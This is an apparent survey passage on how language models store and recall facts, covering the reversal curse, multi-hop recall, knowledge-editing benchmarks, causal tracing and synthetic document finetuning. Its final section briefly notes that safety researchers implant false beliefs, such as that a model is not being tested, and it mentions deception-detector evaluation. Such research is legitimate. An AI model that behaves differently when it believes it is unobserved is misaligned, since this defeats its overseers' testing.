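A model could produce this result without keeping a separate copy of the fact for each format. Suppose an answer depends on two neurons and is correct when its score exceeds 2. Neuron A adds 3 to the score in an open question and 1 in multiple choice, while neuron B adds 1 and 3. Both formats normally score 4. Without A, the open question scores 1 and fails, but multiple choice scores 3 and succeeds. Restoring only A fixes the open answer but not the multiple-choice one. The opposite holds for B. A search would return two sets with no neurons in common, each necessary, sufficient and specific for its format, even though both neurons contribute to both answers. The experiment therefore shows only that the formats rely on the same neurons to different degrees.

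Elhelo and colleagues considered whether a model stores each fact once and uses separate machinery to read it for each question format. If so, switching off the stored fact should impair its recall in every format, and switching off one format's machinery should impair recall of every fact in that format. They found neither effect and rejected the idea. But their search penalized both kinds of damage, so it avoided any parts that would have caused them. Such a search would pass over entity cells, for example, which are used for many questions about one person or place.

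One control would be to run the search on two arbitrary groups of wordings within a single format. If it also found separate sets for those, finding separate sets for different formats would mean little. Redundancy is another open question. If switching off a set destroys an answer, the rest of the model has no complete backup for that format, but switching off any one of many other sets might also destroy the answer. The team propose repeating the search with the first set excluded, to see whether it finds others.

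They also scored how cleanly each set could be removed. A score of 0 means that removing the set destroys its own answer and affects nothing else. Sets for producing an answer averaged 0.11, and sets for recognizing one averaged 0.21. This fits the explanation that recognition relies partly on general associations that many facts share, such as the association of France with Europe.

### What written reasoning adds

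Models often recall more when they write out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. Elhelo and colleagues suspected that the written text lets a model reach a fact through parts tied to other formats. They tested this on Gemma-2-9B with questions about which country a landmark is in. Switching off the parts tied to the format in use cut the accuracy of direct answers by 20% to 72%, but cut the accuracy of answers after written reasoning by only 12% to 30%. They then switched off the parts tied to another format, choosing the one whose loss did the most harm. Direct answers lost at most 8%, and answers after written reasoning lost 11% to 31%.

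The team predicted both results, but there is a simpler explanation. The search tuned each set to break direct answers in one format and spare direct answers in the others. It did not tune the sets on written reasoning, so when the model reasons in writing, they should damage the intended format less and the other formats more, however the model reaches the fact.

Written reasoning also helps in ways that don't involve formats. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) showed this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This alone raised accuracy on one set of factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%, apparently because the model used the extra tokens for computation. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because the model recalled related facts as it reasoned.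 When the researchers gave it a short list of those facts and turned reasoning off, it kept most of the benefit.

### Facts that work in one direction

The clearest evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail some questions about it comes from reversing the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. The largest model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but produced the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts it had learned with the name first, a description made the right name no more likely than a random one. A model can easily reverse such a sentence when it appears in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts stored in the weights.

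The associative memory described earlier shows how a single stored item can have this limitation. With only one fact in it, the matrix is $W = v k^{\top}$, and for vectors of length one,

$$W k = v, \qquad W^{\top} v = k$$

The same weights hold the association in both directions, but recovering the key from the value $v$ requires multiplying by the transpose $W^{\top}$, and a transformer multiplies only by $W$. To answer the reverse question, it needs a second association with $v$ as the key.

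In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, which greatly improved the models' answers to questions that reverse the order of a stated fact. Hiding words anywhere in a sentence and training the model to restore them also helps. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked whether this second method produces one fact that works in both directions or two separate entries. On a simple artificial dataset, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to about 100%. When they never hid the first name in the sentence, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test.

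They also compared the neuron activity behind the forward and reverse answers and found the two far apart. A simple classifier could not distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two separate facts. Some distance is expected because the two states have to predict different words, and the classifier would have missed a nonlinear relation. But together with the fall to 0%, these results favor the view that the model stores a fact and its reverse as two entries.

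Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, favor a different explanation, that the model has the fact but often can't recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could answer two forward and two reverse questions. The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any model. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models associate the two names in a fact in both directions.

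A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't show that one stored fact can answer questions in both directions, because the options contain the missing name. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options. The model can recall where Oasis first played, which is the forward question. A model that reasons before answering can do the same without options, by listing likely bands and checking each one. A fact stored only in the forward direction, from band to venue, would therefore explain both results.

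### Questions that need two facts

To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model must identify Bob's mother and then look up her boss. A standard transformer passes through its layers once per token. If it stores facts about bosses in layer 5 but identifies the mother only at layer 8, it can't go back, so it needs another copy of the fact about her boss in a later layer. If it writes down the mother's name first, it can start again from layer 1 and use the original copy.

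Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for this duplication by measuring storage. Earlier work had found that transformers hold at most about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, so the amount a small model learns suggests how it stores the facts. The team trained small models on up to 250,000 invented people linked by 17 kinds of relation. For two-step questions, the results best fitted a model that stores every fact twice. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the results fitted one copy. The models' mistakes also suggested duplication, because a fact that training had used only in one-step questions, or only as a first step, did not work as the second step of a new question. This evidence is indirect, and the team could not find the intermediate answers inside the models.

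Results for larger models are mixed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two newly learned facts without writing out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine a new fact with one from their original training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues reported that the best models combined facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Models may have a copy in the right place for some kinds of fact but not for others.

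Newer models do much better. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Meaningless filler, a count from 1 to 300, helped the last two models. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%.

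In an informal test with 24 questions, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handled up to four or five steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger set of tests, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, also found much better performance on chains of lookups. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers several times before producing a token. Such a model could return to an early layer for the second fact and would not need a copy of that fact in a later layer.

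Looping alone isn't enough, however. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested an ordinary looped transformer on questions whose intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-step training example, and it answered almost none. They then built three versions that turn the intermediate answer back into an input token's vector before the second pass. Two of them answered nearly all the questions when trained to predict only the answer. In associative-memory terms, the first lookup returns a value, but the second needs a key. When Zhang and Chen trained these models to predict every token, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the models could still recall both facts.

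### Units smaller than a fact

A model may therefore store a single fact triple as several associations. For Home Depot's chief executive, it could have one association from the company to the name, another from the name to the company, and a copy of the first in later layers for questions that reach the company through an intermediate step. The evidence for separate associations is strongest for direction and layer position, because experimenters controlled the training text and the ability disappeared when they left out the relevant examples. The evidence on question formats is also compatible with shared neurons that each format uses to a different degree.

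How a model learns a fact affects which of these associations it acquires. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that a model trained on one repeated sentence could recite a fact much better than it could use it. Training on restatements, questions and implications narrowed the gap to 3 or 4 points. But a model that has learned a fact in many forms may hold it in more places. If its owner changes only the association from Home Depot to Decker, the model could name McPhail as Home Depot's chief executive but still answer "Home Depot" when asked which company Decker runs.

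## What else changes when one fact is edited

Someone who edits one fact in a model wants whatever follows from that fact to change and everything else to stay the same. Most editing experiments only ask the model for the new fact, ask again in different words, and ask about a few similar subjects.

### How researchers score an edit

CounterFact, one of the most widely used test sets, consists of false facts for an editor to install. Suppose one of them puts Paris in Italy. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score such an edit in three ways. The rewrite score compares the rise in the new answer's probability with the largest rise possible:

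$$\frac{p'(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s, r)}{1 - p(o \mid s, r)}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the edit, $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation and $o$ the new object. If the probability of "Italy" after "Paris is located in" rises from 2% to 90%, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score is the same calculation for other wordings, such as "Paris is situated in". The neighborhood score uses a similar subject $s^*$ with the same true answer, such as Marseille, and measures whether the new answer has leaked to it:

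$$1 - \frac{|p'(o \mid s^*, r) - p(o \mid s^*, r)|}{0.5 + |p(o \mid s^*, r) - 0.5|}$$

If the probability of "Italy" for Marseille rises from 1% to 31%, this score is about 0.70.

None of the three scores covers implied consequences. If an edit places Paris in Italy, the Louvre should be in Italy too, but no question tests this. The only unintended change the scores detect is the new answer spreading to similar subjects for the same relation. If the edit also made the model place Marseille in Spain, the probability of "Italy" might not change, and the neighborhood score would then be perfect. The scores also wouldn't fall if the model could no longer give the population of Paris.

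### The Jack Depp example and RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a broader test, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their opening example is the edit "Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp", after which the model should also treat Jack as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. That also depends on the fact that Lily-Rose is Johnny Depp's daughter and the rule that children of the same father are siblings. A model can have both and still fail to treat Jack as her brother. ROME, for example, chooses the new output for Jack's name to make "Johnny Depp" more likely as the father, without using any information about Lily-Rose.

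RippleEdits asks six kinds of question. Applied to this edit, they would look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Jack Depp's sister? | Missing consequence |
| Composition, edited fact first | What is the occupation of Jack Depp's father? | Missing consequence |
| Composition, edited fact second | Who is the father of Vanessa Paradis's son? | Missing consequence |
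| Subject alias | Who is the father of John Christopher Depp III? | Missing consequence |
| Preservation | Which child does Johnny Depp have besides Jack? | Collateral damage |
| Relation specificity | When was Jack Depp born? | Collateral damage |

The edits include 2,000 recent changes to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

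Both kinds of failure were common. After edits by three different methods, GPT-2 answered 27% to 39% of the logical questions correctly. It answered 34% to 39% of the relation-specificity questions correctly, so it had lost more than 60% of these unrelated facts about the edited subject. These failures are less visible in the averages over all six kinds of question, which ranged from 38% to 66% across models, partly because every model did well on aliases.

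The best results came from putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. On popular subjects, LLaMA 7B edited with ROME correctly answered 22% of the logical questions and 21% of the relation-specificity questions. When the prompt instead began with "Imagine that" and the new fact, the unedited model answered 57% and 78% correctly. The model could infer some of the fact's consequences from the prompt, and its stored knowledge stayed intact.

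Adding the new fact to the prompt still scores higher than editing the model's weights. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (August 2026) reports RippleEdits scores for Qwen2.5-7B of 0.44 when a program retrieves the new fact and adds it to the prompt, 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME. These scores can be compared with one another but not with those from 2023, because the scoring may differ.

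RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edited one. As Cohen and colleagues point out, it wouldn't detect that an edit to the capital of France had also changed the model's answer about the population of Poland.

### Questions that build on an edited fact

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, test the implied consequences of edits with questions that need two to four facts to answer. One item changes the creator of the film WALL-E to James Watt and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The answer should be Beijing, because Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow. The full set has 9,218 questions built on false edits and 1,868 built on real changes, such as a new British prime minister.

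The main experiments used 3,000 of the false edits and kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall one by one. Before any edit, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions. After editing with ROME, it gave the new answer for 88.3% of the edited facts and could recall every separate fact in the new chain in 84.6% of cases, but it correctly answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions. Because the model could still recall the separate facts in most cases, damage to them explains little of the drop, and the model had failed to carry the edit into its other answers.

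Edited models may fail two-step questions because an edit to one layer doesn't create a copy of the fact in a later layer, which these questions may require. If so, written reasoning should help, and it did, but only partly. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 19.9% when it reasoned step by step, compared with 39.5% for the unedited model.

In September 2024 Zhong and colleagues corrected the 3,000 questions, some of which had required conflicting facts, so older scores are not strictly comparable with newer ones. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (May 2026) still found that edits usually succeeded but accuracy on multi-step questions was much lower, especially in smaller models. *EngramEdit* (October 2026) reported that the benefit of written reasoning depends on the editing method. EngramEdit attaches new information to short sequences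 of tokens. When the model writes out an intermediate step, those sequences appear in the text and bring in the new information. At every number of steps, written reasoning raised accuracy with EngramEdit and lowered it with three other methods, including one form of finetuning.

### Locating a fact and changing it

If each fact had its own place in the network, editing should work best at that place. ROME's designers chose which layer to edit by causal tracing. In this method, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens so that the model no longer finds the answer, then restores the original vectors at a few layers and measures what fraction of the answer's lost probability returns. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Layers that brought it back to 0.46 would score about 0.5.

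Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. The tracing results were not useful for choosing where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages overstate the case. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Averaged over all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Even for erasing a fact, where its location ought to matter most, tracing did not show which layer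 to edit.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the part of the model that stores it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a mechanism by which this can happen. Suppose a layer's activity has two components. The first differs between two prompts, say 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer but is 0 for both prompts. A researcher now copies activity from the first prompt to the second along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The Colosseum's activity changes from $(0,0)$ to

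$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second component is now active, and the model may answer "Paris". The layer then appears to store the landmark's location, even though it played no part in the original answer. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to this kind of intervention. For the edit to work, the layer only has to distinguish the subject from others, because the edit adds a new path from the subject to the answer.

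This also weakens the common argument that a successful edit confirms where something is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that argument on truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, 16 heads chosen for their connection with truthfulness worked much better than random heads. But when the researchers searched for the best possible intervention at each location, random heads often worked just as well, and 5 of 24 single heads matched finetuning the whole model. Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a fact, so the result may not carry over exactly, but the same logic applies to facts.

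Tracing results can also be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the fact linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris traced to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. The mismatch between tracing results and the best layers to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with high tracing scores were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified. Some newer methods don't use tracing. For example, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers by their gradients.

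An edit's success can also depend on which part of the triple the editor works from. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) edited facts by entity and by relation, then tested each edit with both kinds of prompt. Edits by relation succeeded on 91% to 100% of relation prompts but only 16% to 31% of entity prompts. Edits by entity carried over better, with 91% to 97% success on relation prompts, though only about 75% when the researchers reworded those prompts. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. The experiment doesn't establish this, because an edit can work in a different place from where the fact is stored. The two kinds of prompt may instead produce different keys, so that a change made for one doesn't affect the other. Either way, an edit that passes every test from one side may have failed from the other.

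### Predicting collateral damage

An owner can't check every fact after each edit, so it would help to know in advance which ones are at risk. In 2024 Qin and colleagues proposed a measure called GradSim, which compares the gradients of two facts. Suppose an editor takes one small step of gradient descent on fact $i$, whose gradient is $g_i$. The loss on another fact $j$ then changes by approximately

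$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) - L_j(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_j^{\top} g_i$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the step hardly affects fact $j$. The closer they are to pointing in the same or opposite directions, the more the step changes fact $j$. But ROME and similar methods don't take small gradient steps. Each gradient also has one entry for every parameter it covers.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a measure that needs less computation. Their method, CLaRE, runs the prompt for each fact part of the way through the model and takes the residual stream vector at the last token of the subject's name. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity of their vectors. This score resembles the overlap between keys in an associative memory, but omits the correction for correlated keys.

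To test CLaRE, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, edited one fact in each pair using five editing methods, and recorded how much the model's output for the other fact changed. CLaRE's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the measured changes, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. CLaRE was also 2.7 times as fast. Its advantage was largest on Llama 3, the biggest of the three models.

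The correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would rank the facts in an ordinary collection. Baser and colleagues picked pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, whereas most pairs in a large collection would barely affect each other, which makes them harder to rank. CLaRE also predicts how large a change will be, but not whether it is right. A high score for Jack Depp's father and Jack Depp's sister could mean that editing one fact will correctly change the other, or that it will damage an answer that should stay the same. If two prompts begin with the same name, their vectors at the end of that name are identical, so the score is 1 regardless of the rest of each prompt. An owner can therefore use CLaRE to choose which facts to check after an edit, but someone still has to decide what the right answers are.

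### Editing the consequences as well

One way to get the implied consequences of an edit is to work them out first and edit them too. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) do this in *ChainEdit*, using rules they find in Wikidata. They sample 10,000 examples of each relation and look for other paths that often connect the same two entities. For example, the path from a person to their father and then to the father's spouse often leads to the person's mother, which gives the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse. They found 3,120 candidate rules and, with a language model's help, chose about 180 that usually hold.

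In the paper's example, the edit makes Carol the father of Alice. ChainEdit finds the rule that a father's spouse is the child's mother, then asks the model who Carol's spouse is. The model answers "Mary", so ChainEdit adds the triple (Alice, mother, Mary). An ordinary editing method then installs both facts together.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, start with two lists, one of facts that should change with the edit and one of nearby facts that should stay the same. They first tested existing editors on both. Across five methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. This damage was more common when the edit's key was closer to the keys of the facts to preserve. Up to a point,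 closeness also helped an edit spread to the facts that should change, so the same overlap can both spread an edit's consequences and damage other facts.

Their method, joint neighborhood optimization, plans the new outputs for all the facts on the first list together, before it changes any weights. For each fact $i$ with key $k_i$, it looks for an output $v_i$, and it minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\,\lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

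The first term pushes each output toward producing the right answer $o_i$. The second keeps each output close to its old value, more strictly if its key resembles the key of a fact to preserve, as measured by $d_i$. In the third, $s_{ij}$ is large for facts with similar keys, which discourages very different outputs for them because one matrix can't easily produce those. If the planned outputs still don't produce the right answers, the method rejects the edit. On Llama 3 it rejected 3.7% of requests.

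Both groups tested MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads edits over several layers, on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Their results on the popular subjects in RippleEdits, in percent, were:

| Method | Edited fact | Logical consequences | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT alone (Dong and colleagues) | 99.8 | 18.6 | 38.0 |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit (Dong and colleagues) | 90.0 | 58.7 | 41.9 |
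| MEMIT with listed facts (Huang and colleagues) | 95.2 | 58.3 | 43.5 |
| Joint neighborhood optimization (Huang and colleagues) | 96.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |

Dong and colleagues undid each edit before making the next, while Huang and colleagues let edits accumulate, so small differences between the two pairs of rows mean little. When MEMIT received a list, its score for logical consequences roughly tripled in one study, reaching the same level as in the other study, where it also received a list. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having the list rather than from a better way of changing the weights. The list did little to improve the score for other facts about the subject. Joint planning raised that score far more, but without the method's second term it fell from 72.4% to 56.1%. Even with the full method, the model got more than a quarter of these facts wrong, though it may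 never have known some of them.

### Why someone has to list the consequences

Both methods need the list because an edited model rarely infers the consequences on its own. Dong and colleagues tested this using only questions for which the model already had the intermediate facts. After editing with an improved version of MEMIT, the model answered only 19.5% of the logical questions correctly, compared with 71.0% when ChainEdit had installed the consequences. When they included the intermediate fact in the question, the model without ChainEdit still reached only 33.1%.

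Rules can list the other facts an edit should change, but some of their conclusions are wrong. The rule that a child's mother is the father's spouse fails for Jack Depp, because his parents, Johnny Depp and Vanessa Paradis, never married. Other rules allow two conclusions that can't both be true. If an edit makes two people siblings, for example, either person's father could change to match the other's. ChainEdit records both options and leaves the choice to a user or another program. Its rules also cover only relations in Wikidata, and Dong and colleagues warn that the number of extra edits could grow exponentially as they add rules.

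The edit is ambiguous because the triple doesn't specify what else stays true. Belief revision has the same problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the facts that an editor holds fixed the deduction anchor. If the anchor is empty, not even simple consequences follow. To conclude that Lionel Messi plays in Major League Soccer after he joins Inter Miami, the model has to hold fixed that Inter Miami is in that league. If the anchor contains every fact that the new fact doesn't contradict by itself, the fixed facts can together imply contradictions. Liu and colleagues prove that neither choice is consistent for a false edit that conflicts with some, but not all, of what the model knows. When they told models that a city lay near another city in a different country, the models also became less certain which country the first city was in.

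Their method, Self-Edit, starts from a description of the event behind the change. The triple (Home Depot, chief executive, Richard McPhail) doesn't show whether the company now has two chief executives, but the report that McPhail takes over from Ted Decker makes clear that it has one. The model reads the description, writes questions about the event and answers them, using "I don't know" where the description doesn't determine the answer. It is then finetuned on those questions and answers. Because the model works out the consequences of the event itself, it also learns any mistakes it makes in doing so.

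## Teaching a fact through many documents

Self-Edit finetunes a model on questions and answers about one event. Synthetic document finetuning does something similar on a much larger scale. Researchers generate thousands of documents written as if a claim were true, then train the model on them as ordinary text. They don't have to choose a layer or write the fact as a triple. Safety researchers use the method to give models false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing them, and then study how the models behave.

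### From a claim to 40,000 documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Another is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The description adds background, supporting evidence and consequences. It can also settle questions that a triple leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would stay the same length under the new law of gravity.

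A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. Revision helps mainly by making the documents more consistent with the description and more direct in stating the claim, and much less by making them more realistic. This process produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost between $16 and $80 per claim to generate.

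Before training, the researchers add 40,000 pages of ordinary web text and put a short marker in front of every synthetic document. The loss excludes the marker, so the model learns to write about the claim after seeing the marker and is less likely to do so elsewhere. Without these two measures, the model brings up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model that had learned false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug to someone asking about careers in health policy. The standard editing scores would not reflect these irrelevant mentions. Even with both measures, the trained models mention the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

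The training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to each chosen matrix. The corrections normally have rank 64, but rank one also works if training goes through the documents ten times. ROME's update has rank one too, although it changes only one matrix. A simple weight change can therefore give a model a belief that it uses in related tasks, if the training text is rich enough.

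### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
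| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The claim about oven temperature also counts as egregious, partly because the full version includes instructions to use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

Belief depth is the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. The researchers compared teaching facts through documents with prompting and model editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the best. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, which is based on null-space projection.

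The first test is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes the oven temperature should be higher should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A judge model decided whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one. Prompting and training on documents both passed, though egregious claims had less effect on practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The results for events after the cutoff are weaker evidence, because the original model already found many of the false versions plausible. Also, one of the five listed claims, that attackers killed or injured Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, is true.

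Prompting failed the second test, which challenges the belief. In one version, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. Asked about the Kansas vote, the model trained on documents still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly answered that voters had defeated it. On most claims, beliefs from documents also survived four rounds of debate with another model. In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the beliefs, and the model changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

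For the third test, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and labels a statement true or false. They trained it on 200 statements unrelated to the claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually labeled the implanted claim true and the real fact false, except for the most egregious claims. The researchers also trained a stricter probe on data that included implanted claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects before testing it on the last. This probe caught most of the false claims, but it missed all the ones about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

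A probe can distinguish implanted claims from real facts for reasons unrelated to belief, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted claims. The synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does, and the strict probe relied partly on features for what is normal or expected.

AlphaEdit's failure bears most directly on the atomic-fact assumption. It received the same description of the false world, but as a list of one-sentence edits, one for each clause. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is short enough for the method but doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. Adding the state and the subject identifies the amendment, but AlphaEdit takes its key from a single token, and attention has by then mixed the extra words into it. More rewordings of each edit didn't help.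 The comparison shows that one leading editor could not rebuild a connected story from its parts, but it can't show that every list of separate facts would fail, because it changes both the training method and the form of the text.

### Where the documents fail

A model trained on the gravity documents uses the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it can identify the law as the error when the researchers show it a text that asserts the law and ask what is wrong. The oven claim, in the same grade, held up better under reasoning, so the grades are only a rough guide. The probability that the original model gives to the false answer is a better predictor, and explains about 60% of the variation in success on most of the tests. Implausible claims also need more varied text. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000,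 belief in one egregious claim about programming fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible claims barely fell.

It is hard to tell what the training has changed in the gravity model. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have belief-like tendencies, so the main problem in changing their beliefs is measurement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that telling whether training has implanted a belief is about as hard as telling whether an ordinary model has one. In either case, the model may be playing a role, or its answer may depend on the context.

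Two smaller studies found less spread to related beliefs than Slocum and colleagues did. *What happens when you train models on false facts* trained Llama 3 models on such documents and then measured their beliefs with a probe. In the 8B model, the oven documents raised the probability of the target claim by 0.38 and lowered that of related claims by 0.02. Documents claiming that arithmetic varies from place to place raised these probabilities by 0.54 and 0.16. But some of the related claims were only loosely connected to the target. For example, schools may not revise their science curricula when astronomers discover a dwarf planet. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on direct questions, but their behavior on practical tasks did not. Implanting an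 attitude differs from implanting an oven temperature, because a baking program has to use some temperature.

The Llama 3 study also found that the 8B model's probe separated true statements from false ones less clearly in general after training. Before training, the probe gave true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than false ones. Training on false claims reduced this difference to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so the false content may not be the cause.

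### Writing twenty facts in a row

Slocum and colleagues mostly implanted one claim per model, but a model's owner will usually have many facts to add. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10°C. Each update changed weights that the earlier updates had changed.

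In one condition, training repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats. In the other, it used 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it, stated a consequence of it or contrasted it with common knowledge. The test questions required the model to state the fact, apply it or combine it with other knowledge, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

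The obvious explanation is that varied examples store a fact more firmly, but a further experiment rules this out. The team wrote one fact, followed by ten others, and chose the type of training separately for the first fact and for the later ones. The model's accuracy on the first fact was:

| First fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
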